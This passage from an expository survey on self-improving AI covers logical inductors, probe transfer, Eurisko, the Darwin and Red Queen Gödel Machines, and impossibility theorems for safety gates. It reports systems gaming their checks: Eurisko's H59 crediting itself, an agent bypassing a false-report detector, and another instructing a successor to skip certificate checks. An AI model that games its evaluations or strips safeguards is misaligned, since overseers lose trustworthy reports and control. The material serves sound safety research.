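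Wentworth and Lorell calculate an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The coin is flipped 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero, and knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question, roughly as much as when one is 98.4% sure of a yes-or-no answer.

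This bound is an average, which makes it a weak basis for a safety condition. Almost all the uncertainty about the coin comes from biases close to one half. Similarly, a translation of "the level is at most 10" could be reliable except close to 10, where errors matter most.

A useful natural latent doesn't always exist. Two single flips of the coin share its bias, but neither reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier studied a looser kind of latent that the observations don't have to determine. An example is the temperature of a bathroom that has both fogged a mirror and given someone goose pimples. Either sign gives nearly all the information about the temperature that the two give together, but neither reveals the exact temperature. They conjectured that wherever this looser kind exists, so does a variable that either observation nearly determines, such as whether the room is above or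 below a certain temperature. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) presented a proof that turned out to have an invalid step, and a new proof followed in August 2026.

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is a serious restriction, since systems often replace a model because its predictions were wrong. De Blanc's two corridor models, for example, predict different positions for the agent after three moves to the right. The theorem can still apply to the parts of the world that the old model predicted correctly. Wentworth and Lorell recommend natural latents to scientists who want their concepts to survive in future theories.

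But nobody has proved that the concepts people care about, such as harm or consent, are natural latents of any set of observations. Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of minds to use natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that explain what different observations have in common. Their argument is informal, and they add that the agents would still have to find out which words refer to which latents. The theorem also covers only what the chosen observations share. If both gauges always jam at 9 when the water rises above that mark, the natural latent is the number they show, not the water level.

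### Do concepts survive when a language model changes?

Researchers can test this on language models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's internal activations. Applying an old probe to a new model is like using a fixed version of de Blanc's φ, because it translates the new model's states into an old category such as "harmful request".

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained such probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other had learned from reasoning text written by a stronger model. The direction that separates unsafe from safe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes still worked about as well as before. On the main test, the chance that a probe ranked a random unsafe request above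 a random safe one changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A probe measures only movement along its own direction, so large changes in other directions don't affect it.

However, a stable translation can still be a translation of the wrong concept. The probes had partly learned to detect requests that merely sound harmful. On a separate test, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that contained alarming content.

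A stable probe also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the information as before. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Probes for a text's authorship carried over with little loss when applied to activations from the model reading the text. At the position where the model forms its answer, the information became harder to recover in four of six model families, even with probes trained on the new version. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for the carried digits in arithmetic worked about equally well before and after post-training, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions didn't change the carries correctly. A safety monitor could therefore keep tracking a variable that no longer controls,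 or never controlled, what the model does.

All these successors started from the weights of the old model. Replacing a model with an unrelated one is a harder test. Tsatsos cites earlier work that found that directions for detecting hidden misbehavior carried over between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. Even the same training procedure may not lead to the same predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that larger models trained from different random starting points converged faster than smaller ones. The smallest models differed about as much at the end of training as at the start, so they wouldn't meet Wentworth and Lorell's condition of equal predictions.

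There can also be several good descriptions of a single model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into a few entries from a large dictionary of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) trained such dictionaries twice with different random seeds. With 512 entries, 91.8% had a match in the other dictionary, but with 32,768 entries only 54.5% did. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) counts two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.7, so matching features can be up to about 45° apart.

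*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes evidence that the unmatched features lie in groups of directions that recur across dictionaries, and that each dictionary divides the same group differently. A safety condition that refers to a whole group might therefore carry over more reliably than one that refers to a single feature.

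## Logical inductors: trusting future beliefs without a proof

People often trust conclusions they can't yet prove, including ones they expect to reach tomorrow. An agent that acts only on proofs can't do this in general, because of the Löbian obstacle. Several researchers have therefore tried to replace proofs with probabilities.

### A way around the liar paradox

The language of arithmetic can't define "true" for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar paradox. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole". Their system gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ), and the sentences may themselves mention P. It obeys a reflection principle for all fractions a and b:

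if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

Suppose the system gives "the tank will overflow" a probability of 0.3. The system is then certain that this probability lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and also between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.3.

This small uncertainty is enough to avoid the paradox. Let L be the sentence "P(L) is below 0.5".

1. If P(L) were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that. But that is what L states, so P(L) would be 1.
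2. If P(L) were above 0.5, the system would be certain that L is false, so P(L) would be 0.
3. So P(L) is exactly 0.5. The system knows that P(L) is extremely close to 0.5 but not whether it is below, and it gives each possibility a probability of one half.

If the system had to know its probabilities exactly, the third case would fail too, because the system would be certain that P(L) is 0.5 and therefore that L is false.

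The result has serious limits. The proof shows that such probabilities exist but not how to compute them, as Yudkowsky explains in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. The system is also certain of some false sentences. Let M be the sentence "P(M) is below 1". By the argument in step 1, P(M) can't be below 1, so M has probability 1 even though it is false.

The reflection principle is a fact about the system stated from outside it. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*, the system can be certain that its probabilities obey the usual laws. But it must assign zero probability to that claim being true together with a version of the reflection principle stated in its own language.

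### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that a computer can, in principle, carry out. On each day n, the method sets a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence φ. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%.

A separate program called the deductive process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The prices should become reasonable long before the proofs arrive.

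Garrabrant and colleagues define "reasonable" in terms of traders. A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. It must produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, considering every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far. A logical inductor is a computable market that no such trader can exploit.

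Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader can buy one share a day. Once the deductive process outputs the theorem, every share is worth $1. This market is not a logical inductor, because the trader then gains 50 cents a day without limit after risking a fixed amount.

The same reasoning forces the prices to follow patterns. Suppose a program writes down statements of the form "simulation n of the water tank ends without an overflow". Running the simulation would prove each one, but simulation n takes 2ⁿ days. If the price of statement n on day n kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make at least 5 cents. So from some day on, the price of statement n on day n must be at least 95 cents, even though the proof is still far off.

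Traders must also respond continuously to prices, so a tiny change in price can't switch a trader from buying to selling. Otherwise traders could profit at any price on the sentence "my price today is below 80 cents", by buying it at 79.99 cents and selling it at 80. With continuous traders, a logical inductor's prices for a series of such sentences, one per day, approach 80 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor that simulates more traders each day and limits their losses. It then searches for prices at which the traders' combined orders on day n can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so their total gain over all days is at most $1.

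### The self-trust theorem

Let "later" be a day f(n) that comes after day n. Roughly, the self-trust theorem is:

probability now of φ, given that P_later(φ) > p, is at least about p

The exact version uses a series of sentences φₙ and thresholds pₙ, one for each day:

Eₙ(φₙ × Iₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ)

Here Eₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Iₙ is 1 if the later price is clearly above pₙ, between 0 and 1 if it is only slightly above, and 0 if it isn't above pₙ. The symbol ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as n grows.

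Suppose a logical inductor gives a 30% probability that a new tank controller is safe. It also gives a 20% probability that its price for this claim will be clearly above 95 cents in a year. Ignoring the shrinking errors, it must give a probability of at least 0.95 × 20% = 19% that the controller is safe and the price rises that far. By a related theorem, today's price must equal the expected later price. So in the cases where the price does not rise that far, the later price must average below (0.30 − 0.19)/0.80, or about 14 cents.

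This resembles the step from "my successor will accept φ" to "φ", which an agent restricted to proofs can't take. The cutoff in Iₙ has to be gradual. Let φ be "the later price of φ is below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so a theorem with a sharp cutoff at 50 cents would be wrong.

### Belief in consistency

Let Γ be the formal system whose theorems the deductive process publishes, and assume that Γ is consistent and contains enough arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every computable function f:

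Pₙ("no proof of a contradiction in Γ has f(n) or fewer symbols") → 1

If f(n) is 10ⁿ, the sentence on day 100 covers all proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than anyone could write down. But the price of "Γ is consistent", with no limit on proof length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because Γ can neither prove nor refute that sentence.

The same applies to a tank controller that is safe but that Γ can't prove safe. The probability of "no overflow in the first 10ⁿ seconds" approaches 1, while the probability of "no overflow ever" settles at a value below 1. A gate that requires a probability of 99.9% would therefore accept the controller on the first claim from some day on, but might never accept it on the second.

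A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic also learns to trust stronger systems in this limited sense. If ZFC is consistent, the inductor comes to expect that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction within f(n) symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that this is easy, because a program could assume that every system is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But they also prove that a logical inductor learns to distrust inconsistent systems. If a fast program lists a series of inconsistent systems, the inductor's probability that system n is inconsistent approaches 1 by day n, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

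### What happens when the axioms change

A logical inductor can adopt a new axiom ψ by conditioning its probabilities on ψ. If ψ is consistent with Γ, the new probabilities form a logical inductor for Γ with ψ added, so all the theorems above apply to the new system. Most of the earlier designs could not guarantee as much for an axiom that the old axioms don't imply.

But the new axiom may be false, like "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". An inductor for Peano arithmetic that adopts this axiom assigns a probability approaching 1 to the claim that the controller waiting for a contradiction will eventually let water flow. Yet on day n, it assigns almost no probability to water flowing within 10ⁿ seconds.

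Other changes fall outside the theorems. The deductive process can add sentences but never withdraw them, so if it publishes a false axiom about a valve, the price of that axiom approaches 1 no matter what happens to the tank. If it publishes a contradiction, no assignment of true and false fits the sentences it has published, so no trader counts as exploiting the market and any computable prices satisfy the definition of a logical inductor. The self-trust theorem also doesn't cover the prices of a successor that uses a different algorithm, only later prices from the same one.

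The guarantees apply only in the long run. Someone could replace the prices on the first million days with random numbers, and the result would still be a logical inductor. A logical inductor is therefore a poor fit for a gate, because a successor installed on one of those days might flood the building or remove the gate. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" and stress that it does not make decisions.

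### From beliefs to actions

Around 2018, researchers proved a limited tiling theorem for an agent that uses a logical inductor to make decisions. At each step, the agent chooses between two actions, and a known formula gives the utility of every infinite sequence of actions. The agent inserts each action into the formula and takes the action with the higher expected utility.

Suppose the agent could instead let another program, B, choose the next ten actions. According to the theorem, the agent's expected gain from doing so, relative to how much is still at stake, eventually shrinks to zero or becomes negative. The agent estimates that its current choice is at least as good as B's. It expects to make the same comparison at the next step, and it can already take that comparison into account because its present expectations match its expected later ones. The proof repeats this argument for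 each of the ten steps.

However, the theorem has several restrictions:

- The agent must be able to work out B's actions quickly and in advance. B can't respond to its surroundings or use the agent's later prices. The theorem therefore gives the agent no reason to approve a successor that is smarter than itself, which was the original problem.
- The number of steps must stay fixed. Each step adds a small error, and if the number of steps grows over time, the errors may not all shrink fast enough. Similarly, a swimmer who is 99% sure of getting through each kilometer has only a 37% chance of swimming 100 kilometers, and may reasonably stay on land.
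- The agent must judge correctly what it would do after a different past. Logical inductors are good at predicting the results of what they usually do, but they get no feedback on actions they never take. Rewriting one's own code for the first time is such an action.
- Utility depends only on the actions themselves. This leaves out cases like Newcomb's problem.

Demski, who worked on tiling at MIRI, took up these problems in a new research program in 2024. In a call for collaborators that November, Demski wrote that no one else who had worked on tiling seemed to be continuing. Demski aimed to find decision theories that an agent would choose to keep, and to prove tiling theorems for them. Demski started from updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned about its situation. The index page *Tiling Agents* on the internet forum LessWrong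 lists lectures on the subject that Demski posted in early 2025.

Demski has lost interest in approaches based on Löb's theorem, because probabilistic results seem strong enough and the solutions they offer look less suspicious. Demski wants to prove that the system as a whole has certain safety properties and would keep them, rather than require a proof that each action is safe. Keeping those properties matters even if nobody plans to let the system modify itself, because if it would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its operators would constantly have to prevent it from getting that chance.

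One reader suggested keeping part of the learning algorithm fixed and letting only the rest improve, because that might be easier to analyze. Demski replied that it is hard to rule out that an algorithm nobody understands contains agents with their own views on self-improvement.

Demski also expects that a full solution for logical uncertainty might reveal little about whether humans can trust an AI, because it would probably assume that the AI's values are completely specified. Later stages of the program would cover uncertain values and agents with different ontologies. One idea for handling different ontologies is a market that can introduce new stocks, which might represent a system that acquires new concepts. Demski called these ideas "murky and speculative".

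### Testing a logic against experience

Morgan Rogers takes a different approach in *Escaping the Loebian obstacle*, arguing that an agent can't prove that the intended interpretation of its logic (its "semantic map") is right and shouldn't try. The agent should start with a tentative belief that its logic is sound, and test that belief.

For example, a chess program that doesn't know about castling will sometimes draw false conclusions, although it follows its rules perfectly. Rogers suggests that the program could then change its logic, change what the symbols refer to, or lower its confidence. It could also learn which parts of its logic work in which situations. Rogers sees this as an advantage over logical inductors, which have to store probabilities for large numbers of sentences and can't restrict themselves to part of their logic.

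Rogers also claims that this view removes the Löbian obstacle. An agent that believes its logic is sound can accept a proof in that logic from anyone, including a successor.

Demski disagreed in the comments, arguing that adding the belief to the agent's logic L as an axiom would only lead back to the ladder of soundness schemas. If the belief stays outside L, Rogers has to explain how it affects what the agent does. Demski repeatedly asked for a sketch of such an agent.

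Rogers replied that the agents should accept only proofs in L, and that whether a successor then acts on its proofs as promised is a separate problem. Rogers also thought that any definition of trust under which an agent can't trust itself must be faulty. Demski took trusting a successor to mean being willing to give it critical tasks, so the separate problem was the one that mattered to Demski. Demski later conceded that it had been "wrong and silly" to insist on a definition that makes the obstacle unavoidable, but still didn't understand Rogers's solution.

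Demski's request for a design seems fair. An agent that acts on an unproved belief in its own soundness avoids the obstacle only because it no longer requires a proof that its successor is safe. Its safety then depends on whether the belief is true and how the agent revises it, and Rogers doesn't specify a procedure for revising it.

A Gödel machine or a logical inductor has no way to recover from a false axiom about the physical world, such as one that rules out leaks. Testing would still help with such axioms, but it can't expose a false claim that water will eventually flow. If a tank's controller has wrongly proved that the level never exceeds 10, an overflow may be the first observation to refute it, unless somebody tests the controller on a simulated tank first.

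## Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine: self-rewriting programs that were built

A program can also rewrite itself without proving anything, by trying changes and keeping the ones that score well. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University began work on such a program, Eurisko, in 1976, long before Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine. As Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO*, the program looked for new concepts in fields such as number theory and chip design, and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its own search.

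### One format for concepts, rules and vocabulary

Eurisko grew out of AM, Lenat's earlier program for discovering mathematical concepts. AM represented each concept as a short test in the programming language Lisp. For example, the test for a set of sets checks that something is a set and that all its members are sets. AM replaced "set" with "list" and got a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept.

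Lenat then tried to find new heuristics in the same way, but the results were terrible. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, many over a page long, and small changes to that much code rarely produced anything useful. He concluded that AM had worked largely because Lisp is so close to mathematics. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown reassess both programs and ask "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that a program discovers. They consider the choice of representation crucial.

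Lenat solved this by dividing heuristics into many small labeled pieces, called slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce useful heuristics again. Eurisko stored everything in this format, including the heuristics, the concepts they worked on, and descriptions of the slots. A heuristic could therefore modify another heuristic or create a new kind of slot.

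When Eurisko was designing computer chips, the slot "Parts" filled up with dozens or hundreds of entries per device. Eurisko used one heuristic to propose splitting any slot this crowded and another to suggest ways to do it. It then replaced "Parts" with separate slots for gates, doped regions, wires and so on. This changed the program's ontology and let Eurisko adapt old heuristics about parts to the new slots. On average, it created one new kind of slot for every seven new heuristics.

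Eurisko steered its search partly with worths, numbers from 0 to 1,000 that it raised or lowered according to how useful something had been. In a war game, it reduced the worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 after many simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armor to resist them.

### The rule that took credit for other rules' work

One of the first heuristics Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it did so well. He eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

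Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He finally put a small amount of code at a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the program couldn't modify. Such code has to protect the records as well as the calculation, because H59 could get a high worth from a correct formula if it could still add its name to the list of discoverers.

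Another heuristic was a rule that all heuristics created by the machine were terrible and should be eliminated. By luck, it was one of the first heuristics Eurisko eliminated, which solved the problem.

Eurisko also rewrote parts of its own code. Lisp has a function EQUAL, which tests whether two structures have the same contents, and a faster one, EQ, which tests whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko correctly conjectured that anything that passes EQ also passes EQUAL, and began to replace EQUAL with EQ to save time. But two separate copies of a list are EQUAL but not EQ, so most of these replacements introduced bugs, although a few improved the program. Milawa would have required a proof before accepting a change like this to its checker.

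Greiner says in *Overview of EURISKO* (1981) that Eurisko could generate new control and inference procedures as well as heuristics. Lenat had stored the program's main control loop in the common format so that Eurisko could improve it. He reports that its attempts "always resulted in bugs", which he blames partly on its poor grasp of programming.

### Winning a war game through loopholes

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of one trillion credits. Designing a single ship involves about fifty factors, according to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). Eurisko simulated battles between fleets and derived design rules from the differences between winners and losers. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982 under changed rules.

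Lenat says that Eurisko mostly found loopholes in the game rather than insights into naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. These designs scored well because the simulation was unrealistic, not because Eurisko had tampered with it, as H59 had with the list of discoverers. That was fine for winning a tournament, but a self-modifying tank controller could exploit a similar flaw in a simulated tank and then flood a real one.

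About every twelve hours of machine time, Lenat removed any of Eurisko's heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarded ones he liked. He gives himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory and Eurisko 40%.

It is hard to tell how much each part of these programs contributed. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, later called AM a success because it did interesting new things, but a methodological failure because nobody ran follow-up studies to find out why. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) is kinder about Lenat's efforts to explain AM's problems, and considers such efforts unusual in a field that tends to abandon projects after a few examples. But Haase adds that the expected generation of automated mathematicians never appeared.

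### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models made it much easier for a program to make sensible changes to its own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial.

The machine starts with a coding agent, which is a language model together with a program that gives it instructions and tools. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round:

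1. The machine picks an agent from its archive. It favors agents that score well and have few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
2. The agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.
4. Better agents get more tasks. On the benchmark SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of the first 60 tasks and ranks among the top two attempts 140 more.

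The agent can rewrite its tools, instructions and way of working, but not the language model or the process that maintains the archive and picks parents. It is less clear whether it can change the tests, because the main description limits changes to the agent's own code, but the ethics statement also lists "evaluation harnesses", the programs that run the tests.

After 80 rounds in the 2025 experiments, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, for example, to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. The gains also carried over to another model. When Zhang and colleagues switched the best SWE-bench agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same model.

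The archive makes bad changes reversible. Twice on the way to the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored lower than its parent, but its descendants did better than all the earlier agents. In a comparison run that kept only the latest working version, one poor change made later improvements harder. A controller running a real tank doesn't have this protection, because restoring its old code doesn't undo a spill.

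Tests are also likely to miss rare failures. A new tank controller that causes an overflow in one run out of 10,000 would have about a 98% chance of passing 200 independent test runs.

A high score may also be misleading. In a side experiment on reducing false reports by the language model, one variant scored well by bypassing the check meant to detect those reports.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

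The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent good at programming tasks will also be good at improving itself. Its 2026 successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, drops this assumption. It scores a whole clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants, by the share of all test tasks that its members have solved. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the idea to the biologist Huxley's notion of a clade.

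Suppose agent A solves 30 of 50 tasks, and its descendants solve 40 of 150. Agent B solves 20 of 50, and its descendants solve 110 of 150. A scores higher than B, but A's clade (A and its descendants) has solved 35% of its tasks, while B's has solved 65%. The Huxley machine is therefore more likely to choose B as the parent of the next agent.

This brings the machine closer to Schmidhuber's original design, in which the value of a rewrite includes everything that later rewrites make possible. An oracle that always gave the true value for each clade would provably be enough to implement a Gödel machine, provided that the standard of evaluation stays fixed. The actual machine instead estimates the value from the tests so far, so an agent with few descendants may get a misleading score.

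### When the evaluator changes too

A program can test code by running it, but some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test. An AI reviewer can score the work instead and improve along with the writer, but the writer's score may then rise only because the reviewer has become more lenient. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns that such scores may reflect a change in what the system measures. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adds that a system that revises its evaluator using outputs the evaluator already selected may reinforce the evaluator's blind spots.

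Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, try to avoid this by dividing the search into periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, a single frozen evaluator grades all the writers.
2. Meanwhile, the search creates new evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, called an anchor. For paper reviewers, the answers are real decisions to accept or reject a paper.
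3. At the end of the epoch, the best new evaluator takes over if it has a higher score on the anchor than the old one. If there is a tie, the old one stays.
4. The machine deletes all the results that the old evaluator influenced. It keeps the others, such as results from running code.

The score in step 3 is a deliberately cautious estimate that the evaluator's true success rate probably exceeds, given its results so far. With the 5th percentile as the cutoff, an evaluator that is right 8 times out of 10 scores about 0.53, while one that is right 75 times out of 100 scores about 0.67. The second scores higher, despite being right less often, because there is more evidence for it.

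Iacob and colleagues also calculate how much harm a mistaken replacement can do. If each estimate is within 3 percentage points of the evaluator's true score on the anchor, a replacement can lower the true score by at most 6 points, because the new evaluator's true score may be 3 points below its estimate and the old one's 3 points above. If every comparison uses fresh estimates, five replacements could lower it by 30 points in the worst case. With exact scores on the whole anchor, every replacement would raise the score on the anchor, though not necessarily on new cases.

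Scores from different epochs are comparable only if they rest on the same fixed answers. Evaluators scored on an unchanged anchor and coding agents scored on fixed tests meet this condition. Paper writers have no fixed answers to be scored against, so the machine can identify only the best writer within each epoch. To compare writers across epochs, Iacob and colleagues had four AI reviewers judge the writers' papers after the search. The table compares two writers from searches of similar cost.

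| Reviewer | Papers accepted, fixed-evaluator search | Papers accepted, Red Queen search |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's prompt-based reviewer | 1% | 2% |
| Reviewer from HyperAgents, an earlier system | 12% | 43% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 81% |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen search | 10% | 29% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% |

All four reviewers accepted more papers by the Red Queen writer, although the difference for the first is too small to mean much. The table also shows why the machine deletes old results. The same writer gets 1% from one reviewer and 64% from another, so combining their verdicts would be a poor way to measure the writer. No human reviewed these papers, so the result doesn't establish that people would prefer the Red Queen writer's papers.

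The evidence is weaker for mathematical proofs. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7 from three AI graders, compared with 4.07 for an existing system designed by people. Without the grader that came from the Red Queen search, the prover averaged 4.03 and the existing system 4.08. Coding offers a more independent test, because running the code determines whether it works. On new tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE, the Red Queen agent solved 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for the agent from the fixed-evaluator search.

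People can also change the standard on purpose. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that a previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, but it agreed with the real decisions less often than the lenient one did. It was worse by the old standard, so someone had to decide that the new standard was better.

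### What the designers locked

None of these programs had a safety proof that a rewrite could invalidate. The theorems about the Huxley and Red Queen machines concern how well they search, not what their agents might do. But all the designers kept some parts of their systems out of the program's reach:

| Program | What it could rewrite | What it could not rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Concepts, heuristics, kinds of slot and much of its own code | A small protected meta-level, which Lenat added after H59 |
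| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, instructions and way of working | The language model, the archive process and the choice of parents |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agents, the evaluators and the agent that edits them | The code that runs the search and keeps score, and the anchor's answers |

In each case, the locked parts help decide which versions survive. Only Eurisko provides direct evidence that locking them was necessary, because Lenat first tried letting the program modify everything. The other designers locked these parts from the start, and Zhang and colleagues left a modifiable archive process to future work. They also suggest an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest of the system, much like Lenat's meta-level. A 2026 theorem addresses the alternative of storing such invariants inside the program.

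Locking the evaluator doesn't help if its tests reward the wrong thing. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with HyperAgents, a system in which one agent can rewrite a second agent and its own method of improvement. The experimenters planted tasks with self-signed security certificates, which ordinary checks reject. The first agent responded by giving the second a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean set of tests.

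## The 2026 impossibility theorems: can any gate bind a system that redesigns itself?

Several authors have argued that even a locked gate can't bind a system that is free to redesign itself, and in 2026 some of them offered proofs. These proofs often rule out less than they first appear to.

### No gate is right about every program

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser and colleagues define a gate as a program that always finishes and decides whether a candidate should replace the current program. They prove that no gate can be both sound, meaning it accepts only improvements, and complete, meaning it accepts every improvement.

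This is close to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Suppose the current controller of a water tank sometimes lets it overflow, so any controller that never does is an improvement. For any program h, we can write a controller that holds the level at 5 while running h in the background, but floods the tank if h ever finishes. This controller is safe only if h runs forever. A gate that recognized exactly the safe controllers could therefore determine whether any program stops, which is impossible. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

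Moser and colleagues go further and construct a specific candidate that a given gate gets wrong. For the tank, it would be a controller that contains the gate's code and can produce its own source code, as a Gödel machine can. It runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the gate expects:

- If the gate accepts it, it floods the tank, so the gate is not sound.
- If the gate rejects it, it holds the level at 5, so the gate has turned down an improvement and is not complete.

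The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behavior and can take at least two values, one better than the other. The paper comes with Lean proofs of its three main theorems.

A search can fail even if it only has to find one improvement among many proposals, rather than judge every proposal correctly. Suppose the program that generates proposals offers one new controller and otherwise only copies of the current one. The new controller runs the search and behaves well only if the search doesn't choose it. If the search chooses it, the tank floods. If the search chooses a copy, nothing improves, and if it chooses nothing, it misses an improvement. The search fails even if it can read the generator's code.

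Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always finishes, and is wrong with probability at most one third. Another program could go through all of the finitely many possible sequences of flips and give the more likely answer. That program would be a sound and complete gate that flips no coins.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, and a system that sees enough of the gate's decisions can learn to predict them. The theorems are only about programs, so they don't cover a gate that asks a human, though the human may still be wrong.

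### What a cautious gate gives up

A gate is sound if it rejects everything, or if it accepts a candidate only with a proof, from true axioms, that the candidate is an improvement. Moser and colleagues point out that the proof-based gate is incomplete because it misses infinitely many improvements, so their theorem about gates limits progress rather than safety.

In the tank example, a program could list every controller the gate would ever accept by going through all possible proofs. But no program can list all the safe controllers and nothing else. If one could, we could run it alongside a search for overflows, and every controller would eventually turn up as safe or unsafe, which would solve the halting problem. The gate must therefore miss infinitely many safe controllers, because if it missed only finitely many, adding them to its list would give a complete list of the safe ones.

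However, a gate can reject a safe program and still accept another program that does the same thing. Suppose the gate accepts any code whose output passes through a fixed last line that caps the flow at the safe maximum of 10 − x, where x is the current level. A timer closes the inlet if the code takes too long, and the code can't skip or change the line or the timer. The gate can verify this just by reading the text. It rejects every controller without the line, including safe ones, but adding the line to a controller that already respects the limit doesn't change its behavior. The gate can accept even the troublesome candidate once the line is added, because the line reduces any flow that would flood the tank.

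The main reply to Rice's theorem is that designers can restrict themselves to programs they can verify and don't have to judge arbitrary ones. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, accepts that programs designed with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem, despite being skeptical of safety guarantees in general. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having at most 100 states, but objects that safety is about what a system does. In the tank example, though, a property of the program's text guarantees its behavior.

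The example is easy because the controller can enforce the limit one second at a time. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for "do no harm". For a complicated requirement, any rule simple enough to verify may also exclude behavior that people want.

### Finite lifetimes and limited tests

Rice's theorem applies only if there is no limit on how long the programs may run. If a Gödel machine has a known lifetime, one can in principle find out what a program does in that time by simulating it on every possible input.

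Moser and colleagues prove a similar result for gates. Suppose a gate considers a fixed number of candidates, limits the time for generating them, and simulates each for at most T steps. It can then find an improvement, as measured within T steps, whenever the candidates include one. A candidate that does the opposite of what the gate predicts is no longer a counterexample, because it would have to run the gate. That takes more than T steps, so the candidate would run out of time before it could do anything good.

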